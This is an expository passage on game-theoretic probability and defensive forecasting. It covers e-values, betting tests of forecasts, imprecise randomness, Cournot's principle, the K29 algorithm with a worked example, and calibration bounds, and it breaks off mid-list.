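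Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, interprets an e-value of 1/α as a rejection at level α, so an e-value of 20 is a rejection at 5 per cent and an e-value of 100 is a rejection at 1 per cent. In the classical theory, a test at level α rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, and researchers must choose α without looking at the data. Koning considers a researcher who breaks this rule by announcing a rejection at 5 per cent if the p-value is at most 0.05, and at 10 per cent if it is between 0.05 and 0.10. When the hypothesis is true, the p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so each announcement has probability 0.05. Dividing each probability by the announced level and adding the results gives 0.05/0.05 + 0.05/0.10 = 1.5, which violates the condition for e-values that this sum is at most 1.

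Koning shows that this is the only condition that satisfies three axioms. First, whether a procedure is valid depends only on how often it leads to each decision. Second, for a fixed level, the condition agrees with the classical theory. Third, if a lottery that ignores the data chooses between procedures, the resulting procedure is valid if they are all valid and invalid if they are all invalid.

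P-values fail the last axiom. In one of Koning's examples, the first of two p-values falls below 0.01 with probability 0.02, and the second falls below 0.05 with probability 0.08, so neither is valid. But choosing which one to report by a coin toss gives a valid p-value, because wherever one falls below a threshold too often, the other does so less often than allowed, by the same amount.

E-values usually need more data than classical tests to reject a hypothesis. A classical test of the price of 0.1 on 20 pairs might reject it if there are 6 or more mismatches, which has an upper probability of about 0.011. This amounts to a single bet that pays about 89 times the stake if that happens and nothing otherwise. With exactly 6 mismatches, the strategy above multiplies the stake by only 21.6. But with 5, the classical bettor loses everything, while a Skeptic using the strategy above still has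 5.6 times the initial stake and can continue betting.

Some composite hypotheses contain fewer measures than the round-by-round prices allow, so they are easier to refute. The engineer, for example, believes that the mismatch rate has the same value r for every pair, somewhere between 0.05 and 0.1. Suppose the first 1,000 pairs contain 50 mismatches and the next 1,000 contain 100. No test is likely to win against a Forecaster who sells tickets at 0.1 and buys them at 0.05, because her prices allow a rate of 0.05 followed by a rate of 0.1.

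The engineer's hypothesis does much worse. A rival who had predicted this change in advance can divide the probability of the data under that prediction by the highest probability that any r between 0.05 and 0.1 gives them. The highest is at r = 0.075, and the ratio is about 9,600. Dividing by the probability under the true r instead would give a ratio at least as large, with an expected value of 1, so the rival's ratio is an e-value for every r. Nobody could have earned this factor by betting at Forecaster's round-by-round prices. The evidence is against a constant rate, which Forecaster did not claim.

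### What no test can reach

Skeptic has no bet that profits from the first bits or from a run of matches, so neither can count against the one-sided price. A vacuous forecast gives him no useful bet, so his capital never rises above 1 and nothing can refute the forecast. Each measure in a hypothesis adds a restriction on what counts as an e-value, so making a hypothesis vaguer never makes it easier to refute and usually makes it harder.

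Skeptic can still use unpriced events to guide his bets. Suppose half of the first bits are 1, and mismatches occur in 20 per cent of the pairs that start with 1 but never in pairs that start with 0. Overall, 10 per cent of pairs are mismatches, which agrees with the price. If Skeptic bets only after a first bit of 1, with stakes set for a mismatch rate of 0.2, his capital typically passes 20 times its starting value after about 67 such pairs, or about 135 pairs in total. Shafer and Vovk make the same point about rain. Forecaster offers no odds on the day of the week, but Skeptic may bet only on Mondays.

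Nomura, Yamagata and Fujiwara (2026), in *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments*, apply this kind of test to quantum mechanics. Two distant scientists each measure one particle of a pair, choosing one of two settings and getting the result +1 or −1. Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for the results but not for the choice of settings. In the experiment the paper studies, the two results differ with probability about 0.85 for three of the four combinations of settings, and agree with that probability for the fourth.

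No single joint distribution for the results at all four settings gives these odds. Let a and b be the first scientist's results at the two possible settings, and c and d the second's. The odds favour a differing from c, b from c, and b from d, and a agreeing with d. The first three relations imply that a differs from d, so at most three of the four can hold at once. Under any joint distribution, their probabilities therefore average at most 0.75.

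Nomura and colleagues set up a game in which Nature fixes the results for all four settings in advance, and the scientists run two betting strategies. One gains if the frequencies depart from the quantum odds, and the other gains if Nature's assignments are systematically related to the settings. Nomura and colleagues prove that, whatever Nature does, the capital of at least one strategy grows without limit. The game therefore tests the idea that results are fixed in advance without requiring a probability for the choice of settings.

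### Sequences that are random only for an interval

An interval forecast sets a lower and an upper price for each event. Gert de Cooman and Jasper De Bock showed in *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2022) that such a forecast is not always a temporary substitute for an exact number that a better forecaster would find.

They call an infinite sequence random for a forecast if, roughly, no computable betting strategy becomes infinitely rich on it without risking bankruptcy. Every sequence is random for the vacuous forecast. Suppose the mismatch rate alternates between 0.05 and 0.1 from pair to pair. A typical sequence is then random for the constant interval from 0.05 to 0.1 but for no narrower constant interval. If the upper price were 0.09, for example, Skeptic could get rich by buying tickets only on the pairs with rate 0.1. The interval here results from a simplification, because a forecaster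 who noticed the alternation could give an exact number for each pair.

De Cooman and De Bock's stronger result is that some sequences are random for a constant interval but not for any exact forecast that a computer program could produce. We can see why by constructing one. Each program that always gives an exact forecast is a finite text, so we can number these programs, and we assign to each one infinitely many pairs of its own. On a program's own pairs, let the true mismatch rate be 0.1 if its forecast is below 0.075, and 0.05 otherwise. This has two consequences:

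- Skeptic can beat any of the programs by betting only on its own pairs, buying when its forecast is below 0.075 and selling otherwise. He gains on average at least 0.025 per ticket, so with small enough stakes he almost surely becomes infinitely rich.
- If he has to buy at 0.1 and sell at 0.05, none of his bets has a positive expected gain. By Ville's inequality, any given strategy then has probability 0 of making him infinitely rich. Since the computable strategies can also be numbered, with probability 1 none of them does.

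The true rates in this construction are exact, but no program can calculate them, because no program can work out which programs always give a forecast. A forecaster who depends on computation can therefore offer nothing more precise than an interval. The result concerns infinite sequences, so we cannot tell from any finite record that we are in such a case.

### Is every outcome too improbable?

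Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰, yet one such sequence always happens. *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) uses this to argue against a literal reading of Cournot's principle. If events below some fixed probability never happened, and every possible history were less probable than that, nothing could happen. Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy".

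One requirement for refutation is that we name the event beforehand, and we can see why by considering bets on a lottery. The old French lottery drew 5 numbers out of 90, which gives about 44 million combinations. If Skeptic stakes everything on one combination at fair odds and it comes up, he multiplies his capital by about 44 million, and we should suspect the lottery. To be sure of holding the winning combination, he has to bet on all of them, and if he spreads his capital evenly, he ends with what he started with.

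The same reasoning applies when many people test a forecast. If a thousand testers each start with 1 and one of them reaches 1,000, the group may have gained nothing. In *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, Shafer (2024) recommends considering the total capital used, the bettor's reputation and the reasons for the bets.

Before the draw, each combination has a very high probability of not coming up, but we can't predict that all 44 million will fail, because one of them will be drawn. Shafer proposes to predict only those events whose high probability follows from a simple betting strategy. The strategy behind "at most 15 per cent mismatches" takes one line to describe, whereas describing a bet on one particular string of 10,000 bits requires listing the string. This fits the way people test hypotheses, but Shafer gives no exact boundary between simple and complicated strategies, so deciding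 which strategies count as simple takes some judgement.

Partial forecasts reduce the problem slightly. If Skeptic can buy only mismatch tickets, at 0.1 each, a particular pattern with k mismatches has upper probability 10⁻ᵏ, so the pattern with no mismatches has upper probability 1.

### How much capital is enough?

Writers have set very different thresholds for how small a probability must be to count as negligible. In 1777 the naturalist Georges-Louis Buffon considered an event with probability 9,999/10,000 morally certain. Borel regarded a probability of 10⁻⁶ as negligible on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. *External observer reflections on QBism* (2015) describes the choice of threshold as a subjective element in a principle whose users treated probability as objective.

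Shafer and Vovk concede that the choice of limit on a speculator's gains depends on circumstances. For financial markets, they ask how well informed the speculator is and how often we are willing to be wrong, and they admit that the second question brings in informal ideas about frequency. The assumption that no speculator will do ten times as well as the S&P 500 failed for anyone who held Microsoft shares from 1986 to 2000. This does not greatly surprise them, because successive events with an upper probability of 0.1 may happen up to 10 per cent of the time. To predict average share returns well, they may need the much stricter assumption that nobody beats the index even by a factor of 1.25, although they know that this will sometimes be false.

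The threshold matters less for evidence than for predictions. A capital of 15 and a capital of 25 are similar amounts of evidence, and a reader who knows the figure can decide what to do about it. That decision also depends on what other theories are available. Shafer and Vovk agree with their reviewer, Valery Tutubalin, that scientists will not give up an established physical theory, even after repeated failures, until they have a better one. But they disagree with him that a test needs an alternative. For them, any strategy that does not risk bankruptcy is a test, so a bettor can buy tickets that look cheap without a theory of how mismatches arise.

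### Do Bayesians need the principle?

De Finetti thought that an unlikely event cannot refute a probability forecast. In his 1970 textbook he distinguished forecasts from predictions. Someone who makes a prediction tries to guess which possible outcome will happen, while someone who makes a forecast only spreads probability over the outcomes and claims nothing that could turn out true or false. On this view, a person who sees an unlikely event should update by Bayes's rule. Shafer accepts the distinction but considers it reasonable to treat a few probabilities, the simple ones close to 0 or 1, as predictions.

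If both hypotheses are complete, the two approaches use the same calculation. The capital of 100 in the mismatch test is also the likelihood ratio of a constant rate of 0.3 to a constant rate of 0.1. A Bayesian who initially gave the two rates equal probability would now give the 0.3 rate a probability of about 0.99.

The partial hypothesis "The mismatch rate is at most 0.1 and may vary, and the first bits can be anything" does not give the data a probability. To test it, a Bayesian has to choose a weighted average of the measures in the set, which is a complete forecast. The hypothesis can then lose support because that forecast predicted the first bits badly, even though the hypothesis allows any first bits. Skeptic avoids this by betting only on mismatches, at the price of 0.1 that the hypothesis sets. But his capital does not tell us how probable the hypothesis is, and a Bayesian can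 reply that someone who has to act needs that probability.

### Must the bookmaker be neutral to risk?

Koning also examines the assumptions behind the betting interpretation. He imagines a bookmaker who has a probability distribution and decides which bets to accept. Under three axioms about these decisions, the bookmaker accepts a bet exactly when the expected value of some non-negative function of the loss is at most 1. To recover the usual interpretation, in which an e-value is the payout on a €1 stake, Koning must also assume that the bookmaker is risk-neutral. Such a bookmaker is indifferent between losing €50 for certain and an equal chance of losing €100 or nothing.

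Real bookmakers rarely charge exactly the probabilities they believe. Someone who believes that mismatches have a probability of 0.1 but fears large losses might charge 0.15 for a ticket. If Skeptic gets rich at 0.15, he would have done at least as well making the same purchases at 0.1, so the evidence counts against the belief too. A bookmaker with the same belief who enjoys risk might charge only 0.08, and Skeptic could then get rich even if the belief is correct.

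The assumption therefore matters if we want to test what a bookmaker believes. Shafer and Vovk treat the price itself as the claim, and Skeptic's capital measures evidence against that price, whatever the bookmaker's attitude to risk.

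## How does a defensive forecaster keep a chosen test from winning?

In the last section Skeptic used his bets to show that a price was wrong. If Forecaster knows how he will bet, she can use the same bets to choose her prices. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) proves that for yes-or-no outcomes she can always stop him from gaining if the size of his bet changes continuously with her forecast.

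### The theorem and its proof

Each round of the game has four steps:

1. Reality announces any data x that might help with the forecast, such as the air pressure.
2. Skeptic announces a rule S, which gives the number of tickets S(p) he will buy for every forecast p that Forecaster could make. If S(p) is negative, he sells.
3. Forecaster announces p, a number from 0 to 1.
4. Reality announces the outcome y, which is 1 or 0, and Skeptic's capital changes by S(p) × (y − p).

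In the earlier games, Skeptic saw the price before he bet. Here he has to reveal, before the price is set, how his bet will depend on it. If his test is fixed in advance, this reveals nothing new, because everyone can already work out from the earlier rounds how he will bet at each price.

The theorem is that if S is continuous in every round, Forecaster has a strategy under which Skeptic's capital never rises, whatever Reality does. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 either equals 0 somewhere or has the same sign everywhere. So there are three cases:

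- If S(p) = 0 for some p, she announces that p. Skeptic then makes no bet and gains nothing.
- If S is positive everywhere, she announces 1. Skeptic pays 1 for each ticket and gets back 1 or 0.
- If S is negative everywhere, she announces 0. Skeptic gives his tickets away and may have to pay 1 on each.

Suppose the Skeptic who suspects that mismatches occur at a rate of 0.3 can sell tickets as well as buy them. He buys at any price below 0.3, sells at any price above it and does not bet at exactly 0.3. A defensive Forecaster therefore announces 0.3 in every round, so he never bets. If his suspicion is wrong, her forecasts are wrong too, but this test can't detect the mistake.

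Forecaster can also defend against several tests at once. Suppose Skeptic divides a capital of 1 equally among three tests, none of which can fall below 0. The sum of three continuous bets is continuous, so Forecaster can keep the total from rising above 1. Each test started with a third, so none can more than triple its starting capital.

The bet must be continuous, because one that jumps from buying to selling may leave the forecaster no safe forecast. The next section covers this problem. Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory leads to a continuous bet. *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* (Vovk, 2007) traces the restriction to continuous bets to Leonid Levin's work of 1976. Vovk learned the idea from Takemura in June 2004, after Shafer gave a talk in Tokyo.

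### A test that is too easy to pass

The theorem turns any continuous test into a forecasting method, and an obvious first test is the one behind the law of large numbers. In its simplest form, Skeptic buys tickets in proportion to E, the sum of past errors y − p. His bet doesn't depend on the current forecast, so Forecaster has to announce 1 if E is positive and 0 if E is negative.

Vovk (2006) shows the resulting forecasts in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*. If the forecaster starts with 0.5, E is 0.5 after an outcome of 1 and −0.5 after an outcome of 0, so her next forecast is 1 after a 1 and 0 after a 0. From then on she copies the last outcome, and E never gets further than 0.5 from zero.

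*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) opens with the same method but makes the first forecast 0. E is then often exactly 0, so the treatment of ties matters. The paper's rule is to forecast 1 whenever E is 0 or more. If the first outcome is 0, this rule forecasts 1 for the second round, which does not copy the last outcome as the paper describes. To copy it, Forecaster must announce 1 only if E is strictly positive. E then equals the last outcome after each round, so the average error after T rounds is at most 1/T.

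These forecasts pass the test almost perfectly but are bad. On a fair coin, about half of them give probability 0 to what happens next. The test adds up all the errors, so a forecast that was much too high cancels one that was much too low.

### From the law of large numbers to K29

A better test keeps track of where the errors occur. Suppose Skeptic suspects that forecasts near 0.3 tend to be too low. He chooses a weight I(p) that is 1 at p = 0.3 and falls continuously to 0 on either side, and he multiplies each past error by its weight. His bet in the new round is

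I(p) × (sum of I(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) over the earlier rounds i).

He now bets only when the new forecast is near 0.3, and he buys if the outcomes after similar forecasts were higher than predicted. To test the forecasts at every level, he runs many such bets at once, with weights I₁, I₂ and so on centred on points throughout the interval. Their total is

S(p) = sum of K(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) over the earlier rounds i,

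where K(p, p′) = I₁(p)I₁(p′) + I₂(p)I₂(p′) + …

The function K is called a kernel. It is large if some weight covers both p and p′, so it measures how similar the two forecasts are.

Vovk and colleagues get the same formula from the reinvesting strategy for the law of large numbers, in which Skeptic stakes a fixed fraction ε of his capital. For each weight, he has one account that buys and one that sells. When ε is very small, the capital in each account is about 1 plus or minus ε times the weighted sum of past errors. The 1s cancel when he adds the two bets, and the remainder is proportional to the formula above.

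If the weights are bell curves with standard deviation σ, the kernel is approximately

K(p, p′) = exp(−(p − p′)²/(4σ²)).

With σ = 0.01, forecasts that differ by 0.01 have a similarity of 0.78, and forecasts that differ by 0.05 have a similarity of 0.002.

The weights may also depend on the data x. The kernel then compares the pair (p, x) with each earlier pair (pᵢ, xᵢ), and an error counts heavily only if both the forecast and the circumstances were similar. The resulting method is called K29, after the proof of the weak law of large numbers that Kolmogorov published in 1929. In each round, it does the following:

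1. Read the data x and compute S(p) from the record of earlier forecasts and outcomes.
2. Announce a p at which S(p) = 0. If there is none, announce 1 if S is positive and 0 if S is negative.
3. Add the new outcome to the record.

### Finding the root

Perdomo and Recht point out that Forecaster needs to check S only at 0 and 1 before she searches for a root. If S(1) is 0 or more, she can announce 1, because buying at 1 never makes a profit. If S(0) is 0 or less, she can announce 0. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it has a root in between.

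The forecaster finds a root by repeatedly halving the interval. If S is positive at the midpoint, she keeps the right half, and otherwise the left. After ten halvings the interval is 1/1,024 wide, so its midpoint is within 0.0005 of a root.

Computing S takes the most work. With a bell-shaped kernel, every earlier round contributes a term, so each evaluation in round 3,000 adds up 2,999 terms. Some other kernels are built from a short list of features, which are numbers that describe a forecast and its data. Such a kernel multiplies matching features and adds the products. Forecaster can then keep one running total per feature, so the work per evaluation does not grow with the number of rounds.

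### A run by hand

The kernel 1 + pp′ has two features, the constant 1 and the forecast p. With this kernel, Skeptic tests whether the forecast errors add up to about zero and whether they depend on how high the forecast was. Let the first four outcomes be 1, 0, 0 and 1.

| Round | S(p) | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.25p | 1 | 0 | −1 |
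| 3 | −0.5 − 0.75p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 − 0.75p | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 − 0.75p | 2/3 | | |

In round 1 there is no record, so S is 0 everywhere and any forecast is safe. We choose 0.5. The error of 0.5 then contributes

(1 + 0.5p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.25p.

This is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so the second forecast is 1. The outcome is 0, and the error of −1 contributes −(1 + p). Adding this to the previous S gives −0.5 − 0.75p, which is negative everywhere, so the third forecast is 0. The third outcome is also 0, so S stays the same and the fourth forecast is 0 too.

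The fourth outcome is 1. Since the forecast was 0, the kernel is 1 + 0 × p = 1, and the error of 1 adds 1 to S. The new S is 0.5 − 0.75p, which is 0.5 at p = 0 and −0.25 at p = 1. Its root is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3.

The two numbers in this last S are the running totals for the two features. The errors so far add up to 0.5, so the forecasts have been too low on balance, which is a reason to forecast higher. The errors, each multiplied by its forecast, add up to −0.75, mostly because the one forecast of 1 was wrong, which is a reason not to go too high. The two effects cancel at 2/3.

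Skeptic's gains over the five rounds are 0, −0.75, 0, −0.5 and 0, so his capital falls from 1 to −0.25. It can go below zero because the theorem does not require it to stay nonnegative.

### How large the error can be

Perdomo and Recht give a short proof that K29 works for any kernel. Let Φ be the list of features for a round, and let V be the list of running totals, the sum of (y − p)Φ over all rounds so far. Write |V| for the length of such a list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In round T, S(p) is the sum of the products of matching entries in Φ and the old V. Squaring the new V therefore gives

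|new V|² = |old V|² + 2S(p)(y − p) + (y − p)²|Φ|².

The middle term is twice Skeptic's gain in the round, which Forecaster keeps at 0 or below. If no list of features is longer than M, the last term is at most M². So |V|² grows by at most M² per round, and after T rounds

|V|/T ≤ M/√T.

In the run above, V is (0.5, −0.75) after four rounds, and its length divided by 4 is about 0.23. Here M is √2, so the bound is √2/√4, or about 0.71.

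An approximate root is enough. If S(p) is within δ of 0 in each round, the middle term is at most 2δ, and the bound becomes √(M² + 2δ)/√T. As the record grows, S can become steeper, so Forecaster may need a few more halvings to stay within the same δ.

### K29*

Vovk reduces the bound by half with a modified method called K29*, which adds the term

½ K(p, p)(1 − 2p)

to S(p). This term is positive below 0.5 and negative above it, so it pulls the forecast towards 0.5. It comes from an identity that holds whenever y is 0 or 1:

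(y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(y − p).

The second term on the right has the form of a bet, so Skeptic can include it in his strategy, and by the theorem it then adds nothing to the error. The remaining term, p(1 − p), is at most 1/4, so the bound becomes M/(2√T).

K29* has no free choice in the first round, and its forecasts for the outcomes in the table are 0.5 and then about 0.90, 0.065, 0.022 and 0.62. The wiki page *K 29* uses the name K29 for this second version, so readers comparing sources need to check whether the extra term is included.

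No forecaster can do better than K29* when Reality chooses outcomes to make the errors large. The average of the two possible values of |new V|², weighted p for y = 1 and 1 − p for y = 0, is |old V|² + p(1 − p)|Φ|², because the middle terms cancel. At least one outcome must therefore raise |V|² by p(1 − p)|Φ|² or more, and Reality can choose that one. Vovk proves this geometrically and concludes that the bound for K29* is tight.

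### Calibration and resolution

Forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast was about 0.3, and similarly for every other number. To turn the bound on V into a statement about calibration, we need a kernel with enough features. Vovk uses

K(p, p′) = ½ min(p, p′)² + ½ min(1 − p, 1 − p′)² + 5/6,

for which M² = 4/3. With this kernel, K29 guarantees for every smooth enough weight f that

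|sum of f(p)(y − p)| ≤ M × ‖f‖ × √T.

Here ‖f‖² is the square of the average of f plus the average of its squared slope, so steep weights have weaker guarantees.

For example, let f be 1 at a forecast of 0.3 and fall linearly to 0 at 0.2 and 0.4. Its slope is 10 or −10 over a fifth of the interval, so ‖f‖² = 0.01 + 20 and ‖f‖ is about 4.5. After a million rounds, the weighted errors add up to at most about 5,200. If the weights add up to 100,000, the weighted frequency of rain differs from the weighted average forecast by at most 0.052. For K29*, the bound is 0.026.

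After 100 rounds, the bound is about 52, which rules out very little. By Vovk's rule of thumb, the guarantee is useful only if a group of similar forecasts contains many more than √T rounds. But the same forecasts satisfy the bound for all weights at once, so Forecaster does not have to decide beforehand which levels to check.

A calibrated forecaster can still ignore useful information. If the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, even though knowing whether a round is odd or even is enough to predict its outcome. Vovk calls this a lack of resolution. Forecasts have good resolution if they agree with the observed frequencies on each group of rounds with similar data.

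In the earlier example, half the pairs start with 1, and only those can be mismatches, at a rate of 0.2. A constant forecast of 0.1 is also calibrated there but has poor resolution. Forecaster can improve the resolution by including the first bit in the data and setting the kernel to 0 between pairs with different first bits. K29 then runs separately on each kind of pair. After 10,000 pairs of each kind, its average forecast for either kind is within about 0.012 of the actual frequency of mismatches, so it is close to 0.2 for pairs that start with 1 and close to 0 for pairs that start with 0.

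Good calibration and good resolution do not guarantee that the forecasts agree with the frequencies on rounds where both the forecast and the data are similar. Suppose half of all days are windy, and a forecaster says 0.3 on half of the days of each kind and 0.7 on the other half. On calm days it rains half of the time after either forecast. On windy days it rains 10 per cent of the time after a forecast of 0.3 and 90 per cent of the time after a forecast of 0.7. Each forecast matches the frequency of rain over all the days on which it is made, and the average forecast for each kind of day matches the frequency of rain on those days. But it rains on half of the calm days with a forecast of 0.3.

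Skeptic could make money from this by betting only on calm days and buying or selling according to the forecast. A kernel that compares forecasts and data together protects Forecaster against such bets. Vovk calls the resulting property "calibration-cum-resolution". He shows that when the data range over a closed and bounded region, some forecasting method makes the average of f(p, x)(y − p) tend to 0 for every continuous weight f.

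### Experiments

Vovk and colleagues tested K29 on artificial data, using the bell-shaped kernel with σ = 0.01 and ten halvings per forecast. They compared it with Laplace's rule, which forecasts (k + 1)/(n + 1) in round n after k ones. On 1,000 random bits, each with probability 0.5 of being one, the two gave almost the same forecasts.

They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. Laplace's rule reacts slowly because it gives equal weight to all past outcomes. With about 500 ones among the random bits, its forecast is still about 0.25 after the 1,000 zeros. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly, because each zero that follows a forecast near 0.5 adds an error of about −0.5 there, which makes S negative around 0.5 and shifts the root. When the ones began, K29's forecasts rose towards 1 but stayed around 0.5 for a while on the way.

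Vovk and colleagues compared the methods on a single artificial sequence by plotting the forecasts, without scoring them. The experiment shows that K29 can follow a sudden change, but not that it forecasts real events better than other methods.

Defensive forecasting has also been tried on real data. In an October 2004 study listed among the Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group's *Working Papers*, Vovk ran K29 on a popular benchmark data set. Vovk and colleagues report in their 2005 paper that it performed well there, but they give no figures. Shafer and S. Ring applied defensive forecasting to bond yields in a 2010 paper, which is listed in the references of *Que-sais je?* (2017). Yields are not yes-or-no outcomes, and *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, extends the theorem to more general outcomes.

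### What the guarantee is worth

K29's guarantee requires no assumption about how the data arise, and it holds even if Reality tries to make every forecast wrong. Most theories of learning do make such an assumption, for example that the observations are independent draws from one distribution.

The forecasts can also support decisions. Suppose someone has to choose an action in every round, and the loss depends on the action and the outcome. Perdomo and Recht let this person choose whichever action would have the lowest expected loss if the forecast were the true probability. They then argue in three steps:

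1. With suitable features, the total actual loss is close to the total loss that the forecasts predicted.
2. In each round, no fixed action has a lower predicted loss than the chosen one.
3. The predicted loss of any fixed action is close to its actual loss.

So the person does almost as well as with the best fixed action, which is known only afterwards. If the loss of any action differs by at most B between the two outcomes, the person's total loss after T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed action by at most 2B√(2T). The proof requires the difference for the chosen action to change continuously with the forecast. With squared error as the loss, B is 1, and the excess over 10,000 rounds is at most 283, or about 0.03 per round.

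How good this is depends on how good the best fixed action is. Perdomo and Recht stress that if this benchmark is poor, the forecasts may be equally poor, and that nobody can guarantee in advance that the benchmark will be good. They describe defensive forecasting as correcting past mistakes. K29 computes its forecast from the record in the same way whether or not the next outcome is related to the earlier ones. We can treat the forecast as information about the next outcome only if we assume that the process will stay roughly as it was, and the theorem does not justify that assumption.

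Vovk points out that the true probabilities can do worse than other forecasts by some measures. If we forecast 10,000 tosses of a fair coin with the true probability of 0.5, the errors typically add up to about 50 in one direction or the other. If we copy the last toss, they add up to only 0.5. The true probability is still better in this case because its average squared error is 0.25, while that of copying is about 0.5. But K29 forecasts can also be expected to have better calibration and resolution than the true probabilities when the kernel is much richer. Vovk has little doubt that the true probabilities are still more useful, but finds it unclear in what respect.

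Shafer concludes from the success of defensive forecasting that the crucial question is whether people agree on a repetitive structure, not whether a valid objective model exists. Somebody has to decide what counts as another round of the same kind and which data make two rounds similar. In K29, whoever picks the kernel makes these choices, and if the kernel is poor, the forecasts can pass the test and still miss an obvious pattern.

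Good forecasts may also lead to bad decisions if the decisions influence the outcomes. Vovk gives an example in which a person chooses 0 or 1 in each round and Reality always makes the same choice. The person loses 1 if both choose 0, nothing if both choose 1, and 2 if the choices differ. If the person believes that Reality will always choose 0, they choose 0 and lose 1 in every round. The forecast of 0 is correct every time, so no test of the forecasts would show that choosing 1 would have avoided the loss.

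## What does it show that a forecaster passes its tests?

A defensive forecaster can pass any continuous test without knowing anything about what she is forecasting, so it is unclear what we can conclude from a good record. There are some tests that every forecaster who follows a fixed rule fails, and others that almost anybody passes.

### A Reality that contradicts every forecast

Suppose Reality answers 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. If Forecaster says 0.3 it rains, and if she says 0.7 it stays dry. Strict calibration looks separately at each number she has announced. The strict calibration error is the sum, over all these numbers p, of

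|rainy days after p − p × all days after p|.

Every day adds an error y − p of size 0.5 or more. The errors at any one number all have the same sign, so they never cancel, and after T days the total is at least T/2.

*Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer 2005) shows how a Skeptic who knows how this Reality behaves can double his capital every day. If his capital is K and the forecast is p, he buys K/(1 − p) tickets when p is below one half and sells K/p tickets otherwise. With a capital of 7 and a forecast of 0.3, he buys 10 tickets for a total of 3, collects 10 when it rains, and has 14.

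They trace the argument to Hilary Putnam in 1963 and to Philip Dawid's comments on a one-page article, Oakes (1985), *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Dawid had proved that a forecaster who takes her forecasts from a probability measure must be certain, under that measure, that they will be well calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any measure would be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes shows that no measure is. In his version the weather is random, but the chance of rain never equals the forecast. For example, after any forecast p above one half, it rains with probability 1 − p.

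If Forecaster follows a fixed rule, Reality can respond to the forecasts without watching them. Anyone who knows the rule can work out the first forecast, Reality's response, the second forecast and so on, and write down the whole sequence before the game begins.

But failing the strict test is not always serious. Suppose that Forecaster alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 against this Reality. It rains after every 0.49 and never after 0.51, so her strict error is 0.51 per day. Yet her forecasts are always close to one half, and it rains on half of the days.

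Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, show how tiny changes to forecasts can greatly increase the strict error. If it rains on half of T days and the forecast is always 0.5, the strict error is zero. Adding a different tiny amount to each forecast makes every number occur only once, so the errors on rainy and dry days no longer cancel, and the strict error rises to about T/2.

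### Tests that treat nearby forecasts alike

One way around the problem is a gentler test, which goes back to work by Sham Kakade and Dean Foster. The smooth calibration error is the largest possible sum of f(p)(y − p) when the weight f lies between −1 and 1 and has a slope no steeper than 1. In the example, the weights at 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02, so the weighted errors on rainy and dry days nearly cancel. The total grows by about 0.005 per day instead of 0.51.

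K29's guarantee already implies that a fixed rule can pass this test on every sequence. Ji and Gu cite an algorithm published in 2025 that keeps the forecasts within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of perfect calibration after T rounds. After a million rounds, changing the forecasts by an average of at most about 0.002 would make them perfectly calibrated.

Ji and Gu prove that an error of order √T is unavoidable. In their proof, Reality chooses outcomes at random, making a 1 more likely if the forecasts so far have been too low on balance and less likely if they have been too high. To reduce an accumulated error, Forecaster then has to overshoot, forecasting too high when her forecast is above one half and too low when it is below. The weight f(p) = ½ − p detects this. If Forecaster instead lets the error build up to √T/3, Reality repeats the same outcome until the end, and the error never shrinks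 again.

### Forecasts drawn at random

Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that Forecaster can also pass the strict test by drawing each forecast at random, provided that Reality must choose the outcome before seeing the forecast.

Suppose Skeptic buys one ticket when the forecast is below one half and sells one otherwise. If Forecaster always says 0.5, Skeptic sells every day and gains 0.5 each day that Reality keeps it dry. If Forecaster instead tosses a fair coin each day to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, Skeptic is equally likely to gain 0.51 or lose 0.49, whether or not it rains, so his expected gain is 0.01 a day. If she halves the gap between her two numbers every day, his expected gain over the whole game is at most 0.02.

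Vovk and Shafer extend this to any bounded bet, continuous or not, that Skeptic reveals before the forecast. Because Skeptic can combine many tests into one, a single lottery in each round protects Forecaster against all of them. Skeptic does not become infinitely rich, with probability 1 under Forecaster's own randomisation.

The gap must be able to keep shrinking. If Forecaster may use only two decimal places, Reality can make it rain with probability 0.495. The Skeptic above then gains at least 0.005 a day on average, whatever Forecaster does. V'yugin (2008) proves a general limit of this kind in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*. The guarantee requires that there be no restriction on how precisely Forecaster computes her forecasts.

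Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, derive both solutions from the idea of choosing forecasts so that the expected track record can only improve. For continuous tests, Forecaster can do this with a single forecast, found by a fixed-point argument. For the strict test, Forecaster needs a lottery over forecasts, which the minimax theorem provides. A 2007 working paper by Vovk, listed by the Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group, connects the two solutions by smoothing Skeptic's bets until they are continuous.

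### How small the strict error can be

The guarantee for randomised forecasts is weaker than the one for smooth calibration. Foster and Vohra's method has an expected strict error of order T^(2/3), which for a million rounds is about 10,000. A later proof by Sergiu Hart helps to explain this number. Imagine that Forecaster knows the probability with which Reality will choose 1, and rounds it to the nearest of 100 levels. Two errors arise:

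- Rounding shifts each forecast by at most 0.005, which adds up to at most 5,000.
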